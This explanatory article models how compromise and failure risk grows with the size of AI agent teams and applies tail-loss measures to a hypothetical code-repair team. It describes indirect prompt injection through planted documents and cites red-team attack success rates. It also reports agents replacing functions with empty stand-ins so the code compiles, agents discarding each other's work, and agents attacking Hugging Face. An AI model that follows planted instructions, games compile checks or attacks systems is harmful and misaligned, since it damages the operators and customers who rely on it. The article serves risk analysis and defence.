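# How failure risk grows with the size of AI agent teams, and why average and extreme outcomes differ

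## Agent teams, compromised agents, and average versus extreme risk

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and plans again. A team is several agents that work on one job and can affect each other's work. During 2026 several developers released products that run teams of dozens or hundreds of agents.

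A larger team has more places where something can go wrong, and problems can spread between its members. How risk grows with team size depends on whether risk means the chance that some member misbehaves, the average damage per job, or the chance of extreme damage. In one team, some member may misbehave in almost every job without doing much damage. Another team may do little damage on average but still ruin the company that uses it once in a thousand jobs.

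### A team that repairs code

Suppose a company wants to repair a large, old code base. An orchestrator, the agent that divides and assigns the work, splits the job into 100 parts and gives each to a different subagent, an agent that works on one part and reports back. The subagents read outside documents, including library manuals, answers on public forums and bug reports from strangers. Each time an agent reads one, it has an exposure, an occasion on which it could become compromised. Ten of the subagents also have deployment rights, so they can put changed code straight into the service that customers use, while the other 90 can only propose changes. The company configures all 101 agents itself and can stop any of them.

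This design is common. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for agent teams, describes an orchestrator that plans the work, hands each step to the most suitable agent and keeps a record of progress. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can work somewhat differently. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the model, Claude, writes a script that starts the subagents and stores their intermediate results, and only the final answer goes back to Claude. In Anthropic's short sample script, one agent lists the files that need checking and the script assigns another agent to each listed file, so any file the first agent leaves out goes unchecked.

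A real example comes from Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript programs. In an account on Bun's website, the engineer Jarred Sumner describes using teams of Claude agents to move its code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. At one stage, 64 agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote a fix, two reviewed it, and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to find what was wrong with the code.

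### Team sizes in 2026

Current products allow teams of well over 100 agents. Anthropic caps a workflow at 1,000 agents per run, with 16 running at once by default and 256 at most. The typical run is probably far smaller, since the default guideline for Claude is to use fewer than ten agents, and a warning appears once a workflow schedules more than 25. In *Agent Swarm*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one orchestrator can direct up to 300 subagents. One of the company's examples, a search for the leading YouTube creators in 100 fields, used all 300.

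Teams of research agents have grown larger still. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 concurrent agents solved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, sending 2.7 million messages as they worked. Nearly 100 agents needed about 50 hours for a related problem on the Euler equations.

These figures do not all count the same thing. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* mentions hundreds of agents working in parallel on the Bun port, while Sumner counts 64 at a time; the larger figure may include agents that replaced others. The total over the whole run matters for the number of exposures, but the chance that agents interfere with each other depends more on how many work at once and how much contact they have. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes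 a project in which thousands of agents each examined one genetic change in mouse brain cells, and the researchers then combined the findings. That job required much less contact between agents than the mathematics did.

A bigger team also doesn't always do better work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten. Beyond ten, the main gain was speed. A team of 100 agents was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up when they had more time. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley did find one task that a team could finish and a single agent could not. But if the Anthropic pattern is typical, a company that goes from ten subagents to 100 takes on ten times as many agents that could fail, and the main benefit is that the job gets done sooner.

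### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when it acts against its operator's intent. Here the term covers intrusion, its usual meaning in computer security, as well as serious error and misalignment that arises in the agent's context.

The obvious way for an attacker to compromise an agent in the code-repair team is indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in a forum answer or a manual, and the subagent that reads the page follows it as though it came from the company. Kavathekar and colleagues test this, as well as attacks in which they rewrite the standing instructions of one agent, or of several that then collude. Tests with rewritten instructions start with agents that are already compromised, so they can measure the consequences but not how often agents become compromised.

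Misalignment can arise in context without an attacker. Something that happens during the work, perhaps an obstacle or a series of messages from other agents, leads the agent to pursue goals its operator would reject. This seems to have happened when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A year earlier, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) focused mostly on unreliable agents and gave little attention to deceptive ones, because they judged that most risks to organisations then came from a lack of capability. That focus was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now.

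Serious error is the most ordinary cause. About two minutes into one stage of the Bun port, an agent ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code. Another agent ran the command that restores such changes, and then came a command that discards uncommitted work. The agents were undoing each other's work, though none had a hostile aim. Sumner stopped the run, banned the commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. A fix that fails to compile doesn't count as a serious error, because it is routine and the next check catches it. A company's count of compromised agents will depend heavily on where it draws the line between a slip and a serious error.

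The simplest mathematical model of a team gives each agent its own chance of becoming compromised, independent of the others, so the failure of subagent 12 is no evidence about whether subagent 13 will fail. Sporadic errors fit this model best, because a language model's output varies from one sample to the next, and a careless deletion in one file need not be connected to the work on another. Stray hostile documents might also fit if they come from unrelated sources and each subagent reads different pages.

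Many errors, however, are systematic. At another stage of the Bun port, Claude was asked to get all the code to compile and replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The problem stopped within hours after Sumner added one rule to the reviewers' instructions, which suggests that Claude was misreading the request rather than making random errors. TinyFish, a company that publishes a newsletter on AI agents, describes a small study by Aman Mehta in which 71% of Claude's failures across repeated runs came from the same wrong interpretation. A hundred subagents given the same ambiguous instruction could all misread it in the same way.

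The model fits deliberate attacks badly when the attacker can choose a page that many subagents will read. It also fits badly when misalignment spreads through messages or comes from a goal that all the agents share. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent teams, treats "loss of independence" as a separate risk, which occurs when agents that should supply independent evidence become strategically or statistically dependent on each other. In the code-repair team, this would undermine the reviewers first, because two approvals are worth little more than one if both reviewers would miss the same flaw.

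### Whether, how many, and how much harm

People often use "the risk of a compromise" for three different quantities: whether any agent in the team is compromised during a given run of the job, how many agents are compromised, and how much harm follows, in money, lost data or whatever else the company cares about.

Two runs of the code-repair team show how much these measures can differ. In one run, 40 subagents misread the company's style guide and rewrite thousands of comments in the wrong language. An engineer soon notices and discards the changes. In the other, a single subagent follows a planted instruction. It happens to be one of the ten with deployment rights, and it ships code that deletes customer records. Both runs count the same if we measure only whether any agent was compromised. The style-guide run is forty times worse by number of agents, but the other run causes almost all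 the harm.

The probability of at least one compromised agent is the easiest of these to calculate, and if agents fail independently, it approaches 1 as the team grows. But it doesn't take into account whether a compromised agent could do significant harm. In their 2025 study, Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between a failure mode, which is the mechanism by which a system can fail, and a risk, which also takes into account the failure's probability and the severity of its consequences.

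Security tests tend not to measure the severity of successful attacks. In Kavathekar and colleagues' tests, a direct prompt injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own request, counts as successful if an agent calls the tool named in the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which this happens. Because the rate averages yes-or-no results, it doesn't measure how much damage an attack does, and an attack that succeeds 2% of the time could be a nuisance or a disaster.

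### Mean loss and the tail

Once a company can measure harm as a number, it can assign a loss to each run of the job. The mean loss is the average over all possible runs, weighted by probability. The tail is the rare, most harmful end of the range of possible losses.

Suppose the company compares two team designs. In design A, only a person can deploy code. The subagents' work gets little checking, and half of all runs end with $2,000 of rework. In design B, reviewers check every change, so most runs cost nothing extra and one in ten costs $1,000. But ten subagents have deployment rights, and in one run out of 1,000, one of them destroys customer records, which costs $900,000. These figures are invented, and the table assumes 1,000 equally likely runs of each design.

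| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no loss | 500 | 899 |
| Runs that lose $1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Runs that lose $2,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Runs that lose $900,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantile loss, worst 1% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $2,000 | $90,900 |

The total loss over 1,000 runs is $1 million under either design, so the mean loss is the same. A large firm that runs the job thousands of times a year and can absorb a $900,000 loss might reasonably be indifferent between them, but a small firm should not be if such a loss would bankrupt it.

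Quantile loss, known in finance as value at risk, is the loss that no more than a chosen small share of runs exceed. With that share set at 1%, it is $2,000 for design A and $1,000 for design B, because only one run in 1,000 of design B loses more than $1,000. Design B therefore looks safer by this measure, even though it can ruin the company. Every quantile has this flaw because it marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond that point.

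Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, fixes this by averaging the losses within the worst share of runs. The worst 1% of design B is ten runs, nine that lose $1,000 and one that loses $900,000, so the expected shortfall is $90,900. It depends on the share chosen, rising to $900,000 over the worst 0.1% and falling as a wider share includes more ordinary runs. Whatever the measure, a company that tried design B 100 times would most likely never see the disaster, and would estimate the mean loss at about $100.

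Engineers already apply these measures to networks of simpler agents without language models. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses value at risk and expected shortfall, which it calls average value at risk, to measure the risk that one agent strays far from the group's consensus. It calculates both given partial observations of the other agents, which would be useless if the agents failed independently.

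A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when very large losses are far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Suppose the chance of losing more than $100,000 is one in 100. Under an exponential distribution that starts at zero, each further $100,000 divides the chance by 100, so a loss above $1 million is improbable enough for a company to ignore. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, a loss ten times as large might be only 100 times less likely. The chance of losing more than $1 million is then one in 10,000, which a company that runs many jobs has to plan for.

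Design B has a rare disaster but, strictly speaking, no heavy tail, because its losses stop at $900,000. When a heavy tail has a regular shape, a company can use its moderately large losses to roughly estimate how likely enormous ones are. It cannot use the $1,000 losses in design B this way, because they come from ordinary mistakes and the disaster comes from deployment rights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simulation of attacks on AI agents in finance. Most losses come from profit-driven attacks at the edges of the system, and a separate cluster of catastrophes comes from attacks on the substrate that the agents share. The worst 2.5% of outcomes are all catastrophes of the same size, ten units in the model, and the ordinary losses cannot be used to predict them. Because the simulation uses assumed attackers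 and costs, it cannot show how often real systems behave this way, but it does show that a very large loss can still follow a long record of small ones.

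## If agents fail independently: how risk grows with team size

Suppose each subagent in the code-repair team has the same chance, p, of becoming compromised during a run, independently of the others. Shared instructions and deliberate attacks often break this assumption, but the calculation shows how much of the risk comes from team size alone, and engineers who build agent teams already rely on it.

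### The chance that at least one agent is compromised

It is easiest to start with the runs in which nothing goes wrong. One agent gets through a run uncompromised with probability 1 − p. If the agents are independent, two of them both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other run at least one agent is compromised, so:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

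If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one fails is 1.0% for ten agents, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000, the most agents Anthropic allows in one workflow. The chance passes 50% at about 690 agents.

For small teams, np is a good shortcut. It gives 1% for ten agents and 10% for 100, but for 1,000 it gives 100%, which is far too high. This happens because np is the average number of compromised agents per run, so a run with two compromised agents counts twice even though it is only one run in which something went wrong.

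The chance that at least one agent is compromised is at most np, because adding the agents' separate chances counts runs with several compromised agents more than once. This limit is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the agents fail independently. The chance is also at least p, the chance that any particular agent is compromised. For 100 agents with p = 0.001, it therefore lies between 0.1%, if the agents always fail together, and 10%, if no two ever fail in the same run. Independent failures give 9.5%, which is close to the upper limit. If agents tend to fail together, the chance is lower, but more agents fail on average in the runs that go wrong.

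The curve flattens as the team grows. Adding an agent to a team of n changes the result only in runs where the new agent is the only one that fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^n. The first agent adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and the 1,001st adds only 0.037. Going from ten agents to 100 multiplies the risk by 9.6, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 6.6. With p fixed, risk under this formula never grows faster than team size. Faster growth would require something else, such as harm that takes several compromised agents, or agents that compromise one another.

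Spreading the work over time doesn't reduce the risk either. A team of ten that runs ten jobs has the same chance of at least one compromise as a team of 100 that runs one job.

The same formula also describes a benefit of large teams. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams of language models solve problems, uses it to calculate the chance that at least one agent finds a correct solution, with p now the chance that a single agent succeeds. If each agent solves a hard problem 5% of the time, at least one of 50 independent agents will solve it 92% of the time. The team must still recognise and choose the right answer, whereas a compromised agent with deployment rights can do harm without anyone choosing its work.

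### The product rule for chains of agents

Engineers often use this formula in reverse, to calculate the chance that everything works. An article on teams of agents from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies Lusser's law from reliability engineering: when independent components run in sequence, the chance that the whole system works is the product of their separate chances of working. If each agent succeeds 98% of the time, a chain of three succeeds 94.1% of the time, a chain of five 90.4% and a chain of ten 81.7%. The ten-agent chain therefore fails 18.3% of the time, which matches the any-agent formula for p = 0.02. A chain of 100 would succeed 13% of the time.

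This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the whole job and that nobody repairs it later. In many jobs, a failed step does less damage or can be repaired. The Bun port, for example, had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. If each fix had a 2% chance of being wrong, about 320 would have been wrong on average, and without any checks a clean result would have been almost impossible. But the compiler rejects many bad fixes, and an agent can then try again.

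The article then adds checks to the calculation. If a check catches and repairs a share v of failures, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)v, where p is again the chance of success without the check. With p = 0.98 and v = 0.9, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time, and the ten-agent chain succeeds 98.0% of the time. The 90% is an assumption and will not hold for every kind of failure. The tools the article recommends check whether an output has the right fields, types and ranges. They would catch a garbled answer, but a subagent that follows a planted instruction can return well-formed code, so v could be close to zero for that kind of failure.

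The article also warns that one agent's wrong assumption corrupts the work of every later agent. This dependence doesn't affect the product, because a chain that has already failed cannot fail again. The product is exact, even for dependent agents, if each factor is the chance that an agent succeeds given that all earlier agents did. Engineers who instead multiply the agents' overall success rates can underestimate the chain's reliability. If some jobs are much easier than others, an agent whose predecessors have all succeeded is probably working on an easy one, so it is more likely to succeed than its overall rate suggests.

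### When harm takes several compromised agents

Suppose the company changes its rules so that any two agents in the team can deploy code together, but one compromised agent can't ship malicious code alone. With p = 0.001, the chance that at least two agents are compromised is 0.0045% in a team of ten and 0.46% in a team of 100, so a team ten times as large has about a hundred times the risk.

This happens because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. Any given pair is compromised with probability p², or one in a million, and multiplying the two numbers gives almost exactly the figures above. If harm takes k compromised agents, the number of possible groups is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k agents from n, and each group is compromised with probability p^k. While np is small, the chance of harm is then roughly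 (np)^k / k! for a team much larger than k, so it grows as n^k. The exact formula adds up the chances of every sufficiently large number of compromised agents:

P(at least k) = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

With p = 0.001, it gives these results:

| Compromised agents needed for harm | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
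| 2 | 0.0045% | 0.46% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.000012% | 0.015% | 8.0% |

So risk can grow faster than team size even when agents are fully independent. Requiring two agents to approve an action makes the risk start much lower and is always safer than requiring one, but the advantage shrinks as the team grows. The two-agent rule cuts the risk about 220-fold in a team of ten, 20-fold in a team of 100 and only 2.4-fold in a team of 1,000. A company that sets such a rule for a small team and then expands the team should probably require more approvals.

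The n^k growth also depends on letting any k agents combine, and a company can prevent that. The 64 agents in the Bun port, for example, worked in 16 fixed groups. If a bad fix gets through only when the author and both reviewers in the same group fail, there are 16 dangerous trios. If any three of the 64 agents could pass a bad fix, there would be 41,664. Doubling the team would double the number of dangerous trios with fixed groups, but multiply it by about eight without them. Assigning reviewers in advance therefore keeps the number of dangerous trios proportional to team size, as long as a compromised author cannot choose who reviews its work.

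The figures in the table are too optimistic for reviewers, because a reviewer can let a bad change through by simply missing the problem, without being compromised. If each reviewer independently misses one bad change in five, two reviewers will both miss 4% of bad changes, which is a 25-fold reduction in risk. The calculation with p = 0.001 would suggest a million-fold reduction.

Even that may be too hopeful. If reviewers were independent, each one added would shrink the chance that all of them miss an error by the same factor. When Yang and colleagues went from one reviewer to three on a set of short programming problems, accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.8%, while the team used about 2.6 times as much text. The result doesn't cleanly test independence, because some of the remaining errors may have been ones no reviewer could have fixed. But Yang and colleagues treat their formula for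 independent reviewers as a best case, not a forecast.

### When a majority or all of the agents must fail

In the examples so far, the number of compromised agents needed to cause harm stays the same as the team grows. In a majority vote, that number grows with the team, and adding agents makes the team safer instead of riskier.

Suppose the company gives one task to an odd number of agents, n, and accepts the answer that most of them give. Each agent is wrong with probability q, and in the worst case all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer. The vote fails if at least (n + 1)/2 agents are wrong:

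P(majority wrong) = the sum, from j = (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

A majority vote of three agents is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability q²(1 − q), and all three are wrong with probability q³, so the total is 3q² − 2q³. If q is 10%, a vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, a vote of five 0.86% and a vote of nine 0.09%. If harm requires every agent to fail, its probability with n agents is q^n, which falls faster and is 0.1% with three agents.

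The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this result about juries in 1785. It holds only if q is below one half. If a task is misleading enough that each agent gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three agents is wrong 65% of the time, and larger groups are wrong more often. Voting also loses its advantage when agents make the same errors.

Voting requires several agents to do the same task, but each subagent in the code-repair team works on a different part. The company could assign three agents to each of the 100 parts and take a vote on each part. With p = 0.001, the chance that at least one part goes wrong would fall from 9.5% to 0.03%, even though the chance that at least one agent is compromised would rise from 9.5% to 26% because the team would have 300 agents.

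That protection covers only what the agents decide by vote. If each of the 300 agents can run commands on the company's systems, a compromised one can delete files without the others' agreement, so the 26% figure is more relevant.

### Agents with different chances of failure

Real teams mix models, tasks and permissions, so their members have different values of p. The any-agent formula still works with a separate factor for each agent:

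P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When agents have different probabilities of failure, the union bound is the sum of those probabilities. Suppose ten of the 100 subagents read bug reports from strangers and each have a 1% chance of being compromised, while the other 90 read only official manuals and each have a 0.01% chance. The chance that at least one of the 100 is compromised is 10.4%, and removing the 90 that read only manuals would lower it only to 9.6%.

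When agents fail by chance, their average p is enough to estimate the team's risk. In this example, treating all 100 agents as average gives a risk of 10.3%. The average is much less useful when an attacker can choose a target, because the attacker may pick an agent whose p is far from average.

Models differ widely in how easily attackers can compromise them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, of how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks. The rate ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a team with 99 agents running on the first model and one on the second, an attacker who aims 15 attacks at a random agent would succeed about 3% of the time, while one who finds the weak agent would succeed 94% of the time. When an attacker can find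 and target the weakest agent, the risk depends on the largest p in the team, so adding agents raises it only if a new agent is weaker than all the others.

A weak agent can come from the same developer as the strong ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, includes results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol (the most capable version), 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A company that gives routine parts of a job to a less capable model to save money may be making its system easier to attack.

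The attacker still has to find out which agent is weakest and get it to read a document. A sensible attacker would also consider each agent's permissions, since a fairly robust agent with deployment rights could be a better target than a weak one that can only propose changes.

### Counting exposures instead of agents

All these formulas take p as given, but an agent's p depends on how much work it does. An agent that reads 100 outside documents has more chances to become compromised than one that reads ten. Let r be the chance that one exposure, here one document, compromises the agent that reads it. If exposures are independent, an agent that reads d documents has

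p = 1 − (1 − r)^d

and a team of n such agents has a chance of 1 − (1 − r)^(nd) that at least one is compromised. What matters is nd, the total number of exposures.

Suppose the code-repair job involves 1,000 outside documents, each read once, and r is one in 10,000. If ten agents read 100 documents each, p is about 1% for each agent. If 100 agents read ten each, p is about 0.1%. The chance that at least one agent is compromised is 9.5% in both cases, because the team reads the same 1,000 documents. Keeping p at 1% for the team of 100 would wrongly give 63%, because p falls when each agent reads fewer documents.

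The larger team may even be safer. Each of its agents handles a hundredth of the code instead of a tenth, so a compromised agent can do less damage, as long as the company limits each agent's access to its own part. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the damage this way if every subagent holds the same password to the customer database.

At the other extreme, every new agent adds exposures. If each of 100 agents reads 100 documents of its own, the team has 10,000 exposures instead of 1,000, and the chance rises from 9.5% to 63%. This could happen if the company uses a larger team to research each part of the code more thoroughly, rather than to finish the same work sooner.

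Most jobs probably fall in between. Suppose the 1,000 documents stay fixed, but each agent also reads ten more for context. A team of ten then has 1,100 exposures and a 10.4% chance of at least one compromise, while a team of 100 has 2,000 exposures and an 18.1% chance. Increasing the team size tenfold therefore raises the risk by about three quarters.

The same reasoning applies to careless errors. If the job takes a fixed number of risky commands, dividing them among more agents doesn't by itself create more chances for an error.

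### What attack tests reveal about p

The most direct measurements of r come from tests of prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions. Single attempts succeeded in five of 7,124 test runs, or 0.07%. An attacker's chance of success was 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15, almost exactly what the any-agent formula gives if each attempt is a separate exposure. In the same test, single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reported.

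Although the 0.1% rate matches the p used in most of the examples above, it measures the chance that an attack succeeds once an agent has encountered one. In ordinary use most documents contain no attack, so r is the share of documents that contain an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack and 0.07% of attacks worked, r would be 0.00007%, and a team that read 1,000 documents would have a 0.07% chance of being compromised this way. A company would also have to add the risk of serious errors or misalignment that arises without an attacker, which the rate doesn't include.

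Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked against several models, so they are probably stronger than a typical planted instruction. It also tested the Claude models without the extra filters that many of Anthropic's products use to detect injections. Both choices could make the measured rate higher than the rate in ordinary use.

Against a determined attacker it could be much too low. Gray Swan also builds an automated attacker, Shade, which improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios. Anthropic reports that, on the same 40 coding scenarios, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and a stronger version in 90.93%. Against Fable 5.1 the rates were 9.26% and 56.87%, and the extra filters reduced the stronger version's rate to 12.80%. Anthropic regards these conditions as unusually generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't normally know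 the target's set-up in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about strangers who plant instructions on public pages, but it is less reassuring if an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise in private.

The Fable 5.1 result also depends on which model answered. When a safety filter detects a request that may involve hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Without the injection filters, every successful attack involved a request that the older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company could therefore believe that all its agents have the same p when some of them are running on a weaker model for part of the job.

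Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, the Shade attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker had roughly a 7.5% chance per attempt. If the successes had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about nine scenarios. For a company, the number of agents doing the vulnerable kind of task could matter much more than the total number of agents.

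This is also why repeated attacks don't always follow the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test of an older model in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. A mixture in which attackers have a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest fits better, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures might also fit.

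Large collections of attacks can be less varied than they look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think this happened because the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. Failed attacks can be repetitive too. After 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using such systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

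The choice of attacker can therefore affect the risk more than team size does. If ten subagents each face one attack and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 0.7% at the 0.07% rate from the competition attacks. It is 75% at the 12.80% rate for the stronger version of Shade, even with the filters on. Increasing the team from ten agents to 100 at a fixed p can raise the chance at most tenfold.

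## Agents that share a model or an input can fail together

The 100 subagents in the code-repair team probably run on the same model, follow the same standing instructions and read the same style guide. A weakness in the model or a planted instruction in the guide could compromise many of them at once. This kind of event or flaw is called a common cause. It can make it far more likely that half the team fails in the same run without changing the average number of compromised agents.

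### A model with one common cause

In the simplest model, each run goes one of two ways. With probability c, a common cause compromises every agent. Otherwise, each agent becomes compromised independently with probability s. One agent's overall chance of being compromised is then

p = c + (1 − c) × s

The whole team gets through a run only if the common cause doesn't occur and no agent fails on its own, so

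P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^n

Suppose the team has 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of being compromised. In the table, that 1% stays fixed, and only the share of it that comes from the common cause changes.

| Chance of the common cause (c) | Average number compromised | At least one compromised | At least 50 compromised | Correlation between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 63% | below 10^-70 | 0 |
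| 0.001 | 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |

In the second row, the common cause accounts for about a tenth of each agent's failures. It slightly lowers the chance that anything goes wrong, because some failures that would have been spread across many runs now happen in the same run. But it raises the chance of losing half the team from practically zero to 1 in 1,000 runs. A company that looked only at the average, or only at the chance of any compromise, would hardly notice the difference.

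The last column gives the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. In this model it is c(1 − s)/p. When s is small, that is close to c/p, the share of an agent's failures that come from the common cause.

Making the team larger doesn't reduce this risk, although it would if the agents were independent. The chance of the common cause stays at one in 1,000 whether it compromises ten agents or 1,000, so a larger team can lose more from the same event.

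Common causes most weaken safeguards that rely on several agents not failing together. Take the earlier team of ten, in which each agent has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and suppose a tenth of that risk comes from a common cause. Under a rule that requires two agents to approve an action, the risk is that at least two are compromised, and it rises from 0.0045% to about 0.014%, about three times as high. Under a rule that requires three, the risk rises from 0.000012% to about 0.01%, more than 800 times as high. With the common cause, requiring a third approval lowers the risk only from about 0.014% to about 0.01%.

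Real common causes rarely compromise every agent. Some subagents may never open the style guide, and others may ignore the planted instruction. The correlation between pairs of agents also doesn't determine how likely a mass failure is. Suppose each agent's chance of failure varies smoothly from job to job because some jobs are more dangerous, and no single event compromises the whole team. With the same 1% average and the same correlation of 0.10, a standard model of this case, the beta-binomial distribution, gives about a 20% chance of at least one compromise and less than a 0.01% chance that half the team is compromised. Most experiments measure only pairs, so they can show that agents aren't independent but not how often a whole team would fail.

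### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Their calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on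 a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, eight or more independent programs would have failed on the same input in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

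Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted by the software writer Jack Ganssle. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. One experiment on one problem couldn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. At NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

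Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 opening tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially difficult, so an unclear specification can cause agents to fail together even when no one intends it to.

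Majority voting among three programs still cut failures about threefold, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131. About two thirds of all possible trios never failed. But the expected number of joint failures implies that if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

These results also give rare evidence that programs often failed in large groups, not just in pairs. A vote of three can fail only on an input where at least two programs fail, so all the lost votes came from the same 429 inputs. The average trio lost on about 30% of them, which is the rate expected if about 18 of the 48 programs had failed on each input.

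### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

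Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But if a misleading question leads most of a team to the same wrong answer, a vote will still choose that answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to mark other models' work overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was larger for models from its own company. In the code-repair team, a reviewer that shares the author's misunderstanding of a function would tend to approve the faulty code.

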